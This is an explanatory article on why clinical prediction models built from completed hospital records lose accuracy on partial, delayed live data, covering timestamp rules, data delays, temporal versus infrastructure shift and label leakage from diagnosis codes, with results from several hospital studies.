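# Clinical AI trained on complete patient records and used on partial, delayed live data

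## What does a hospital record contain at the moment a prediction is made?

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's data to estimate the risk of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), transfer to intensive care or death in hospital. Most draw on the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps each patient's measurements, orders, notes and bills. Researchers build a model from the records of past patients, whose outcomes they know, by looking for patterns that connect data from early in a stay with what happened later. The hospital then runs the model on current inpatients, hoping that staff can act on its warnings.

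A past patient's record is finished. The laboratory has returned its results, nurses have completed their entries, staff have corrected at least some of the mistakes, and billing staff have assigned diagnosis codes. At three in the morning on the first night of the same stay, much of this information did not exist yet or was only on a piece of paper in a nurse's pocket. A model trained on finished records has to make predictions from unfinished ones in live use, so its accuracy on the finished records may be a poor guide to its accuracy in the hospital.

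The record holds several kinds of data, which researchers call modalities. Laboratory results, vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate) and medication entries are structured values that fit into tables. Notes and radiology reports are free text. X-rays and scans are images, and an electrocardiogram is a waveform. A multimodal model combines two or more modalities. Each modality reaches the record by its own path, through a laboratory analyser, a nurse at a keyboard or a radiologist dictating a report, so some arrive later than others.

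### Two routes from the bedside to a model

Researchers rarely work in the hospital's own clinical databases. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers usually copy the data into simplified tables in a separate warehouse, which researchers then clean and turn into model inputs. They receive the completed record, which is the patient's data as they stand after discharge, including late entries, corrections and billing codes.

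In clinical use, a trigger such as a new laboratory result or a timer makes the hospital's software query the clinical database, package the patient's data and send them to the model, which returns a risk. The live feed is the data that a hospital can deliver this way while staff are still treating the patient. Albu and colleagues expect hospitals to reuse the research queries and code for this step. That keeps the processing the same, but the data can still differ because a query run at 03:00 returns less than the same query run a month later.

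Sometimes a hospital cannot use its research data pipeline for live predictions. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes an infection-risk model at the University of Michigan, where data took between a day and a week to travel from the health record to the research warehouse, too slow for same-day predictions. The team therefore built a second pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours, which is the length of a typical nursing shift and the longest that staff there may take to record non-urgent information. A live feed may therefore add its own delay to those already caused by staff and the laboratory.

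Much of the published research uses one public dataset of completed records, MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its first decade, 2008 to 2019. The dataset has grown since. *M3*, a paper on querying it with language models, reports about 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive care stays. One part of the dataset covers the whole hospital (laboratory results, cultures, medication, billing), another covers the intensive care bedside, and a third holds free text, made up of radiology reports and discharge summaries. Clinicians cannot write a discharge summary until the stay is nearly over.

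To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the intervals between events, so the dataset can still be used to measure how long a result took to come back.

### Three times and one rule

Three points in time matter for every prediction. Event time is when something happened to the patient, for example when a nurse drew blood. Availability time is when someone could first read about that event in the record. Prediction time is when the model must give its output.

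MIMIC-IV stores two times for most laboratory results, in columns named "charttime" and "storetime". According to the online MIMIC documentation, charttime is usually when the specimen was taken, and storetime is when care providers could have seen the result. For bedside entries in intensive care, storetime is when staff validated the measurement.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, a system for converting hospital records into research data, write the rule for using an item in a prediction as a pair of conditions. For an event *e* and a prediction time τ:

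t_event(e) ≤ τ and t_available(e) ≤ τ

A model may use an item only if the event had happened and its information was readable by the time of the prediction. The availability condition excludes the most items, such as blood tests that are still in the laboratory. The event condition excludes entries that staff make ahead of time. Albu and colleagues note that ward transfers can appear in the system before care on the new ward begins. If a clerk enters a transfer at 02:30 that takes place at 05:00, a prediction made at 03:00 may not use it, because the patient has not moved yet.

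Yang and colleagues apply the rule to a real patient from MIMIC-IV. For a prediction made 44 hours after admission, the rule withholds the results of a thyroid test and a vitamin B12 test, because the blood sample dates from hour 40 but the results became available at hour 48. In the open sample of 100 patients that includes this case, availability time was later than event time for 71% of events that had a time.

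However, the rule depends on accurate timestamps. Where a source gives no availability time, Yang and colleagues use the event time instead and flag the item. They had to do this for 11.3% of timed events in the full MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. On the Colorado data, the availability condition therefore filters out almost nothing, no matter how late the entries were.

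Timestamps can also make the rule too strict. Another patient in the sample had a lung-washing specimen from hour 554 whose result is listed as available at hour 2,013, about two months later. Doctors may well have known something sooner, because laboratories usually report interim findings on cultures. Johnson and colleagues say that MIMIC-IV keeps only the final interpretation, so a researcher who applies the rule may leave out of the model's input information that doctors already had.

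Albu and colleagues advise researchers to filter a model's inputs by the time they were registered in the system, but to date the outcome by the clinically relevant time. Kidney injury, for instance, would be dated to when the blood sample showing it was taken, not when the laboratory reported the result.

### Why entries arrive late

A clinician orders a laboratory test, a nurse collects the sample, and the laboratory analyses it and releases a preliminary result, followed by a final, validated one. *MILM* (2026), which presents a language model for intensive care data, reports the total delay from charttime to storetime in 3,404 MIMIC-IV stays. The median was 65 minutes for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 32 minutes for a white blood cell count, and three minutes for glucose, probably because glucose analysers are close to the bedside.

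These delays do little harm at the 24-hour mark, when an average of 2.74 laboratory results per stay, or 3.3% of the total, were still pending. They affect early warnings most, which are the ones hospitals most want, because a much larger share of results is pending soon after admission. The patients had about 82 results each in 24 hours, or 3.4 an hour, and with an average delay of a little under an hour, roughly three results will be pending at any moment. If tests came at a steady pace, the same three results would be pending out of about ten when a model ran three hours after admission.

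Imaging takes longer because a radiologist must read the images, then write and sign a report. In the *MILM* data, the median report arrived 3.2 hours after its charted time, but some took far longer, which raised the average to 5.7 hours. At 24 hours, 13.5% of reports were pending. Emergency patients seem to get their reports faster. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested early diagnosis on 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, found a median delay of 1.8 hours for reports and 1.2 hours for laboratory results. Both sets of figures come from one Boston hospital, and *MILM* selected patients with at least 64 laboratory results in a day, who are unlikely to be typical.

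Vital signs and other nursing observations appear in the record only once a nurse enters them. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who enters a wound-care observation at 10:13 and dates it 08:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. Software can add further error. If a nurse does a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, the system may file it under 08:00, the scheduled start of the shift. The record then places the observation more than an hour before it happened and three and a half hours before anyone could read it. MIMIC's *Time types*, part of the documentation for an older version of the dataset, traces this practice to paper charts with hourly boxes, where something recorded at 04:23 is listed under 04:00.

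*Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* (Han, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) measured how long vital signs took to reach the record on a general ward at South Korea's National Cancer Center. When nurses, each caring for five to seven patients, typed in the readings, the average delay was 44.7 minutes. It fell to 4.3 minutes after the hospital introduced devices that transmit blood pressure, pulse and temperature directly. Nurses still entered the breathing rate by hand, so parts of a single set of vital signs could reach the record at different times.

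Before the change, the emergency response team reached patients who needed it on the same ward an average of 41.8 minutes after the measurement, slightly less time than the average reading took to reach the record. There were only 15 such patients, so the comparison is rough. But ward staff could call the team directly, and a model that depended on the typed entries would have had little chance of alerting the team before staff did.

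Nurses' accounts suggest that some timestamps do not match when the work was done. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*. One described noticing forgotten assessments just before going home and quickly filling them in. Others described completing assessment forms before seeing the patient, marking a blood transfusion as finished while it was still running, and, when the ward was busy, filling in an hour's observations from the hours around it. Twelve interviews at one hospital cannot show how common these practices are, but they do show that filtering a record by timestamp cannot fully recover what had happened by a given moment, because the timestamps may be wrong.

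The delays that these sources report, side by side:

| Item | Setting | Delay until readable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Intensive care, Boston | 3 minutes (median) | *MILM* |
| White blood cell count | Intensive care, Boston | 32 minutes (median) | *MILM* |
| Creatinine | Intensive care, Boston | 65 minutes (median) | *MILM* |
| Radiology report | Intensive care, Boston | 3.2 hours (median) | *MILM* |
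| Radiology report | Emergency department, Boston | 1.8 hours (median) | Li and colleagues |
| Vital signs, typed by hand | General ward, South Korea | 44.7 minutes (mean) | Han and colleagues |
| Vital signs, sent by device | General ward, South Korea | 4.3 minutes (mean) | Han and colleagues |
| Positive culture | Hospitals in general | Often more than a day | Albu and colleagues |

### Why entries change after they arrive

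An entry that is present at prediction time may change later, as medication orders commonly do. Ötles and colleagues found that physicians frequently cancel or update orders after placing them, and that treatment start and end dates move as the plan changes. The team switched its model from orders to administration records, which staff enter when they give a drug. These records come later than orders but change less.

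Laboratory results go through several versions, from a preliminary value to final validation by a specialist. Albu and colleagues say that the value rarely changes. However, an extraction often keeps only the time of the last modification, so a preliminary result that a doctor read at 03:05 can appear in the research data as if it had arrived at 06:00. At Michigan, the flags that mark a value as abnormal could appear up to a day after the value.

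Diagnosis codes are added last. At the Boston hospital, trained coders assign them for billing after reading the signed notes, and the codes describe the stay as a whole. MIMIC-IV does not give them timestamps. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, excluded the codes because nobody could verify that they were available at 48 hours. The timing of procedure codes is less consistent. Staff may enter the code for a catheter when they insert it, or a coder may add it after discharge during a billing review, and the completed record may give the time of the procedure in both cases.

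Most hospital systems overwrite old values and do not keep a full history of changes. Ötles and colleagues expect most changes to a record to stop within 30 days of discharge. By then the record is stable, but the earlier versions, which were all a model could have seen during the stay, may be gone.

### An invented patient at 03:00

In an invented example, a patient arrives at night with a fever, and the hospital's sepsis model runs at 03:00. A nurse takes her vital signs at 02:00 but has other patients and enters the readings at 04:15. At 02:10 the nurse draws blood for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, and the laboratory reports the value at 03:05. A blood culture drawn at 02:15 shows bacteria on day two. A technician takes a chest X-ray at 02:30, and the radiologist signs the report at 05:40. After the patient goes home, a coder adds the code for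 sepsis.

| Item | Event time | Availability time | What the completed record shows for 03:00 | What a model could have read at 03:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 02:00 | 04:15 | The 02:00 readings | Nothing from this round |
| Lactate | 02:10 | 03:05 | The value | No value |
| Blood culture | 02:15 | Day two | Bacteria present | No result |
| Chest X-ray report | 02:30 | 05:40 | The radiologist's findings | No report |
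| Sepsis code | None; it covers the whole stay | After discharge | Sepsis | No code |

A query of the completed record for everything with an event time up to 03:00 returns the first four rows in full. It also returns the code if the researcher attaches diagnoses to the stay as a whole. The inclusion rule excludes all five items. Using such items in training or testing is temporal leakage, and here it would give the model the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

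At 03:00 the model would have the patient's age, her history from earlier visits and whatever staff had entered on her arrival. If the live feed carries orders, the model would also have the requests for a lactate and a blood culture, which are good evidence of what the doctor suspects. The X-ray image may be ready before the report, but that helps only if the feed delivers images and the model can process them.

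The data available to the model depends heavily on when it runs. A run ten minutes later would include the lactate, and a run at 06:00 would also include the vital signs and the X-ray report. A model that updates every hour would receive most of the night's data before morning, but one that runs once, at 03:00, would never use that data. The culture result and the code would not be available during the first night on any schedule.

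### How researchers score a model

Studies of such models often use four measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

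A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, especially when the outcome is rare. The Michigan infection model had an AUROC of 0.767 in live use but a positive predictive value of 0.026, so it flagged about 38 patients for every true case.

A model would probably score the invented patient's risk as very high if it had her completed record. Given only the data readable at 03:00, it might score her below the alert threshold. She would then count as a missed case, which would lower the model's measured sensitivity.

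## How much accuracy is lost when a model moves from stored records to live data?

A model may be less accurate on this year's live feed than on last year's completed records because the patients and their care have changed, or because the data reach the model by a different route. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of late and missing entries. Ötles and colleagues worked out how much each change contributed for the Michigan infection model, which estimates every inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea.

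### Separating the year from the data route

Temporal shift is a change in patients or care between the training or test period and the period of use. Infrastructure shift is a difference between stored and live data for the same patients, caused by how and when the hospital extracts the data.

The Michigan model ran from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, and clinicians did not see its output. Afterwards the team went back to the research warehouse and extracted the same stays again, as completed records. With the completed records of the year before, that made three datasets. If A stands for the AUROC on a dataset, then

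total gap = A(stored 2019–20) − A(live 2020–21)

Subtracting A(stored 2020–21) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

total gap = [A(stored 2019–20) − A(stored 2020–21)] + [A(stored 2020–21) − A(live 2020–21)]

total gap = temporal shift + infrastructure shift

The temporal part compares data from two different years, obtained the same way, while the infrastructure part compares two versions of the same patients' data.

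| Part of the gap | Calculation | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal shift | 0.778 − 0.783 | −0.005 |
| Infrastructure shift | 0.783 − 0.767 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.778 − 0.767 | 0.011 |

The negative sign means that the model did slightly better on the later year's patients. Comparing the old stored result directly with the new live one would therefore have put the loss in accuracy from the live feed at 0.011 instead of 0.016. Ötles and colleagues think the pandemic made the later year's infections easier to predict. They guess that stricter gowning and gloving prevented many infections that patients would have caught in hospital, and that the remaining ones were more predictable.

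These numbers are small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with no loss. The interval is wide mainly because infections were rare, with 157 in the first year and 188 in the second. The infrastructure part was not statistically significant either. However, the team calculated its intervals by resampling the stored and live datasets independently, although both contain the same patients. Resampling them in pairs would probably have given a narrower interval for the infrastructure part.

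Nearly all of the worsening in calibration came with the change of year rather than the move to live data. The team measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. The score was 0.163 on the stored data for 2019–20, 0.186 on the stored data for 2020–21 and 0.189 on live data.

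Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems generous. Predicting a 0.6% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.006. With so few infections, the model could score 0.163 only if its highest risk estimate for a typical uninfected patient was around 40%. Its output could be used to rank patients, but not as a probability in either year.

Calibration may shift over time partly because coding practices change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found on stored data that calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, which its researchers identified from discharge codes. They suspect that coding practice had changed, but did not test this.

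The effects of time and infrastructure are also harder to separate than the algebra suggests. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical models after deployment, treats changes over time, changes in patients and changes in workflow as overlapping categories. If nurses on a busier ward began entering vital signs two hours later than before, the completed record would look the same, so the Michigan method would count the loss as infrastructure shift, even though a change in care caused it.

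### Which data caused the loss in Michigan

To find which inputs caused the infrastructure shift, the researchers replaced one group of inputs in the live dataset with the values from the completed records and recalculated the AUROC. If it rose, the live version of those inputs had been reducing accuracy. They did this halfway through the study, on data from July to December 2020, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

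| Inputs replaced with stored values | AUROC after the swap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Diagnoses from earlier stays | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The biggest gain came from medications in earlier stays, which one would expect to be identical in both versions. They differed because the live pipeline had to assemble each patient's 90-day history from the slow research warehouse and new tables of data that had not yet reached it. The pipeline also identified earlier inpatient stays by codes that staff can change later.

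Delays in laboratory results and vital signs apparently did not reduce accuracy, although they were the most obvious possible cause. This model runs once a day, sorts each measurement into one of five bands, and predicts infection at any time in the rest of the stay, so a few hours' delay probably makes little difference. The result might well be different for a sepsis model that runs every hour. The swaps also cover only half a year's infections, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance.

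Ötles and colleagues trace the mismatches to two causes. The first was an engineering fault: the two pipelines processed the same location data from the health record differently, which the team could fix by using the same code for both. Second, staff keep changing entries such as medication orders, which no pipeline can prevent.

Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the stored and live versions at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The two sets of risk scores had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays the two scores were more than 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the live pipeline had not run. The pipeline failed on 10 of 356 days, mostly because of a fault in the admissions data feed. Most of the largest errors therefore came from outages, which a test on completed records would not include.

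### A London hospital group where the better model depended on the data

The Michigan loss was too small to change anyone's view of the model, but at University College London Hospitals, the move to live data reversed the choice between two models. In *Development of a machine learning model*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built models to forecast how many intensive care beds each of three hospital sites would need for patients having planned surgery. They trained the models on operations from May 2019 onwards, using a method that combines many decision trees. Each model estimates every patient's probability of going to intensive care, and the team combined these probabilities into a forecast for the site.

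The simpler model has 31 inputs, such as the planned length of the operation, age, vital signs and laboratory results. The richer model has 38 and can also use the booking form and the pre-assessment, in which staff record the patient's medical conditions and planned destination after surgery. These additional data were 85–95% complete in the completed records but 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet filled in many of the forms. Laboratory results and details of the surgery were 90–95% complete in both.

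Hunter and colleagues measured the forecasts by root mean square error, roughly the typical error in beds per day, with large errors counting for more. The table gives the errors for forecasts made one day before surgery. It includes the hospital's existing method, which counts patients for whom staff have requested an intensive care bed.

| Site | Simpler model, stored | Simpler model, live | Richer model, stored | Richer model, live | Bed requests, stored | Bed requests, live |
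|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

On stored data, the richer model was better than the simpler one at two sites and level at the third. On live data, the simpler model was better at all three. The results for bed requests, the existing method, changed even more. On stored data they looked like the best method at every site, which would have been a good reason to drop the project. On live data they were still the best at site B but the worst at sites A and C. Staff had recorded a destination before the day of surgery in only 51% of cases, and the completed record includes the requests they added later.

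The live test lasted three weeks, which was too short to calculate confidence intervals for the bed forecasts. It covered 710 operations, after which 81 patients (11.4%) went to intensive care, compared with 16.5% in the stored test data. The team did not extract the data for the live period a second time. Hunter and colleagues attribute the worse live results to missing data rather than drift, because both models had been stable over eight months of stored data. But those months ended in December 2023, and the live test began in late April 2024, so the patients could have changed in between.

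The comparison between the two models is more convincing than the decline of either, because both forecast the same operations on the same days. The richer model's error grew more at every site: by 0.39 against 0.18 at site A, 0.61 against 0.45 at site B, and 0.27 against 0.05 at site C. Half-empty forms explain this difference, whereas a change in patients could make both models worse but does not readily explain why the richer one declined more. Hunter and colleagues add that simpler models often transfer better to new data in any case, and over three weeks some of the difference may be luck.

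AUROC alone would not have shown the reversal. On stored data, the AUROC for individual patients was 0.91 for the simpler model and 0.92 for the richer one. On live data, it was 0.88 for both. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, while a bed forecast also depends on the size of the predicted probabilities. If missing forms push many of those probabilities in the same direction, the errors add up in the forecast.

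### How much depends on the hour of the prediction

Several older studies also report results on stored and live data, but without the second extraction needed to separate the effect of time from that of the data route. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital at Duke University in North Carolina (*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, 2020). Shah, Konchak and colleagues predicted deaths and readmissions at four hospitals in Illinois (*Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, 2020). Sun, Depraetere and colleagues predicted delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals (*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, 2022). Razavian, Major and colleagues tried to identify patients in New York who would have no serious event, such as intensive care or death, in the next 96 hours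 (*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, 2020).

| Study | Outcome | Time of the live prediction | Stored AUROC | Live AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brajer and colleagues | Death in hospital | 5–29 hours after admission | 0.85–0.87 | 0.86 |
| Shah and colleagues | Death in hospital | Discharge | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Shah and colleagues | Death in hospital | 4 hours after arrival | 0.91 | 0.77 |
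| Shah and colleagues | Readmission in 30 days | Discharge | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shah and colleagues | Readmission in 30 days | 4 hours after arrival | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues | Average of three conditions | Discharge | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Sun and colleagues | Average of three conditions | End of admission day | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| Razavian and colleagues | No serious event in 96 hours | Every 30 minutes | 0.951 | 0.868 |

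Duke's model lost no measurable accuracy, probably because of when it runs. It uses only data from before the doctor's order to admit the patient, but it runs at 5 a.m. the next day, after the nightly update of the reporting database. Most results that were pending at admission would have arrived by then. This schedule delays predictions by 5 to 29 hours, which may be acceptable for planning palliative care, the team's first intended use, but would be too late for a patient who is deteriorating quickly.

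Shah and colleagues conclude that their models went live without a significant loss of performance. For predicting deaths, that is true only at discharge, when a prediction has little value. Four hours after arrival, the AUROC was 0.12 lower than at discharge for the same patients on the same live system, so a change of year or patients cannot explain the difference.

Many of the model's inputs are diagnoses present on admission, which come from billing codes. In the stored test data, 23.9% of patients had a code for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 3.1% at four hours. For cancer, the share fell from 10.7% to 0.6%. The model treats a missing code as the absence of the disease, so it handled nearly all of these patients as if they did not have it. Medical history from earlier visits was much more complete at four hours, showing cancer in 39% of patients, compared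 with 42% in the stored data. The readmission model uses fewer of the admission diagnoses, which may be why it lost so little accuracy.

Perfect record-keeping would not have closed the whole gap, because four hours into a stay some tests have not been done and some patients have not yet become seriously ill. The AUROC of 0.91 on stored records did not estimate how well the model could perform at four hours, because the researchers calculated it using diagnoses that were complete only after discharge.

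The German study avoids this problem by using the same prediction times for stored and live data. The average difference in AUROC between the two was at most 0.006, while the difference between the day of admission and the day of discharge was about 0.11. The team had also trained its models on both full and shortened records to prepare them for partial data. Individual results varied more than the averages. On the day of admission, the AUROC for delirium at one hospital was 0.853 on stored data and 0.809 on live data, whereas the sepsis models did better on live data. Applying a model to live data from a different hospital lowered the AUROC much more, by 0.08 on average.

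The high figures at discharge are somewhat suspect. Sun and colleagues took the outcomes from discharge codes, which do not record when a condition began. They removed direct mentions of the diagnosis from the inputs, but by the last day the record may still include the condition's treatment and effects, so an AUROC of 0.94 at that point is not evidence that the model can give early warning.

### When a change in patients looks like a data problem

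The fall of 0.083 in New York is the largest in the table apart from the one for the four-hour prediction of deaths. The live feed may not be the cause. This model has few inputs, mainly vital signs, oxygen support and common blood tests, and the team chose them partly because they are reliably available during a stay. If an input was missing, the live system gave no prediction.

Another measure, average precision, improved from 0.886 to 0.908. It summarises positive predictive value over all possible thresholds and tends to rise when the outcome becomes more common. Good outcomes became more common as care improved, with the share of patients who had a serious event falling from 51.6% to 44.0%.

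The mix of patients can also explain much of the fall in AUROC. A patient on a ventilator will clearly not have four uneventful days, so having more such patients makes it easier to rank the whole group correctly. On stored data, the model had an AUROC of 0.951 overall, but only 0.781 at times when patients were not receiving a high level of oxygen support. In the live period, 35% of patients needed an oxygen device beyond a simple nasal tube at some point, compared with 46% before. With fewer easy cases, the AUROC would have fallen even if every value had arrived instantly.

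Predictions were also more frequent on live data. On stored data the researchers made one prediction for each new blood count, usually once a day. The live model made one every half hour, which produced 109,913 predictions for 445 patients in ten days and gave more weight to patients who stayed longer. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* (2024) describes the same effect in a model that estimates how long an operation will last. Its average error was higher live than in an earlier test that counted each operation once. The live system makes a prediction every minute, which gives more weight to long operations, and the error was probably higher because these are harder to predict.

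A change in how common the outcome is can have an equally misleading effect on positive predictive value (PPV). At Duke, a threshold that caught 60% of deaths had a PPV of 12% on the original stored data and 8.5% live. More false alarms might suggest bad data, but the death rate had fallen from 3.0% to 1.6%. If π is the share of patients with the outcome, then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / false-positive rate]

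If sensitivity and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, the fall in the death rate would have multiplied the right-hand side by 0.53 and reduced the PPV from 12% to about 7%. That is below the 8.5% that Brajer and colleagues observed, so the lower death rate is enough to explain the whole decline. The AUROC hardly moved because it does not depend directly on how common the outcome is.

### What newer studies add

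Recent comparisons have not established a typical loss. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, ran a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. The AUROC was 0.76 on stored data and 0.77 live, even though the input distributions changed after the move and a software update renamed medications during the study. The model runs when a clinician orders the test, and its main inputs are age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts, most of which are already in the record by then. However, the interval for the live result is 0.66 to 0.87, so the true loss could be several times as large as Michigan's.

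*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.925 for the original version of a University of California, Los Angeles model that predicts deaths after surgery, and 0.87 for the live version. The original had 58 inputs, including a procedure code that did not exist until after the operation. The live version has 32, partly because that code was unavailable and partly because the live database had limited capacity. The original test also included people who went home the same day, who rarely die and are easy to rank as safe, whereas the live test covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals. The fall of about 0.05 reflects all these differences, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

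Losses also appear in *DEPLOYR* (2023), where live AUROCs for 12 laboratory prediction tasks were generally several points lower, and in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), which tested a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The second paper attributes the decline to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known disappointment, a sepsis model from the software company Epic that had an AUROC of 0.63 at one health system against the company's 0.76–0.83. That comparison involved a change of hospital, so the gap cannot be attributed to live data alone.

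Systematic reviews do not give an average for this loss of accuracy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) did not prioritize a pooled estimate because it judged the literature too varied. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) found that models were no more accurate on outside data than on the developers' own data in every study that reported both, except in one small group of children. But this compares different hospitals and periods, not stored and live data for the same patients.

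An average might not help much, because the size of the loss seems to depend on whether a model's most important inputs are in the record when it runs. At Duke and Stanford, most of those inputs probably were in the record, and the loss was too small to detect. The Illinois model for predicting deaths lacked most of its admission diagnoses at four hours, and the richer London model lacked about half of its forms. A developer can test for this before going live by listing the most important inputs and checking how often each is available at the planned prediction time.

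Once its model is live, a hospital that stores the model's inputs can repeat the Michigan calculation with only one more query of the research database. It should wait at least 30 days after the last discharge to allow time for late changes to the records.

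## How does information from the future get into training and test data?

The Illinois model for predicting deaths scored high on stored records partly because of temporal leakage, since its inputs included diagnosis codes that coders completed after discharge. Researchers usually cause such leakage by accident, because information added late to a record is stored with an early date or no date.

Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a paper on software for detecting leakage, also lists faults that have nothing to do with when information arrived, such as putting the same patient in both the training and the test data. Those inflate test results too, but correct timestamps would not prevent them. Temporal leakage has five common routes:

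| Route | Example | When the information became available |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnosis codes | A sepsis code attached to the time of admission | After discharge |
| Facts about the whole stay | Total length of stay | At discharge |
| Unequal observation periods | Records that stop at the onset of sepsis for some patients and at discharge for others | When sepsis began, or at discharge |
| Text written later | A discharge summary's account of the first evening | Around discharge |
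| Results filed under collection time | A blood culture dated to when the nurse drew the blood | Often more than a day later |

### Diagnosis codes

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, with no vital signs, laboratory results or medications. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A model that relies on a code for brain death is using a record of the outcome it is meant to predict.

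The same team reviewed 100 well-cited studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs. The documentation of both datasets warns against doing so.

The review did not measure how much each study gained from the codes. Doctors usually know on arrival that a patient has diabetes, so that code reveals far less about the future than one for cardiac arrest. Some of the 37 models may therefore have lost little validity. All 100 studies used data from one hospital. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the fault is at least as common in private datasets, which outsiders cannot check, but they have no evidence for this.

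Some datasets flag each diagnosis that was present on admission, but doctors may have discovered the condition days later. Ramadan and colleagues point out that under US billing rules, coders add the flag after they assign the code. In *LeakBench*, an audit of AI agents that build clinical models, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless accept flagged diagnoses from Chinese hospitals as valid inputs for a prediction at admission. That is too generous if the model has to run before doctors have made the diagnosis. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, though insurers' reviews can still change them. Problem-list entries with timestamps are also safer, but MIMIC does not include them.

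### An inflated test and a worse model

Leaked codes can make the test too easy and teach the model to rely on inputs that it will not have in use. Yang and colleagues measured these two effects separately on 131,007 patients from MIMIC-IV. They took each patient's first qualifying stay of at least 72 hours and predicted whether the patient would die by the day after discharge, a proxy for death in hospital. By this definition, 4,185 patients (3.2%) died.

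The inputs were counts of how often each code (for a test, drug, diagnosis and so on) appeared in the patient's history. The team built these histories under three time rules:

- **Availability filtering** applies both of the team's timing conditions, event and availability, to dated items.
- **Event-time filtering** applies only the event condition.
- **Diagnosis backdating** moves every diagnosis from the stay to the moment of admission, as can happen when software converts a table of undated codes into dated events.

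For each rule, the team trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. Every model used the same 104,858 training patients and 13,052 test patients. The team tested each model on histories built under its own rule and under the others. Only the results on availability-filtered histories estimate how a model would do in a hospital.

| Hours after admission | Trained and tested on available data | Trained and tested on backdated diagnoses | Trained on backdated diagnoses, tested on available data | Inflation of the test | Loss from worse training |
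|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 | 0.323 | 0.188 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 | 0.309 | 0.179 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 | 0.298 | 0.185 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 | 0.269 | 0.169 |

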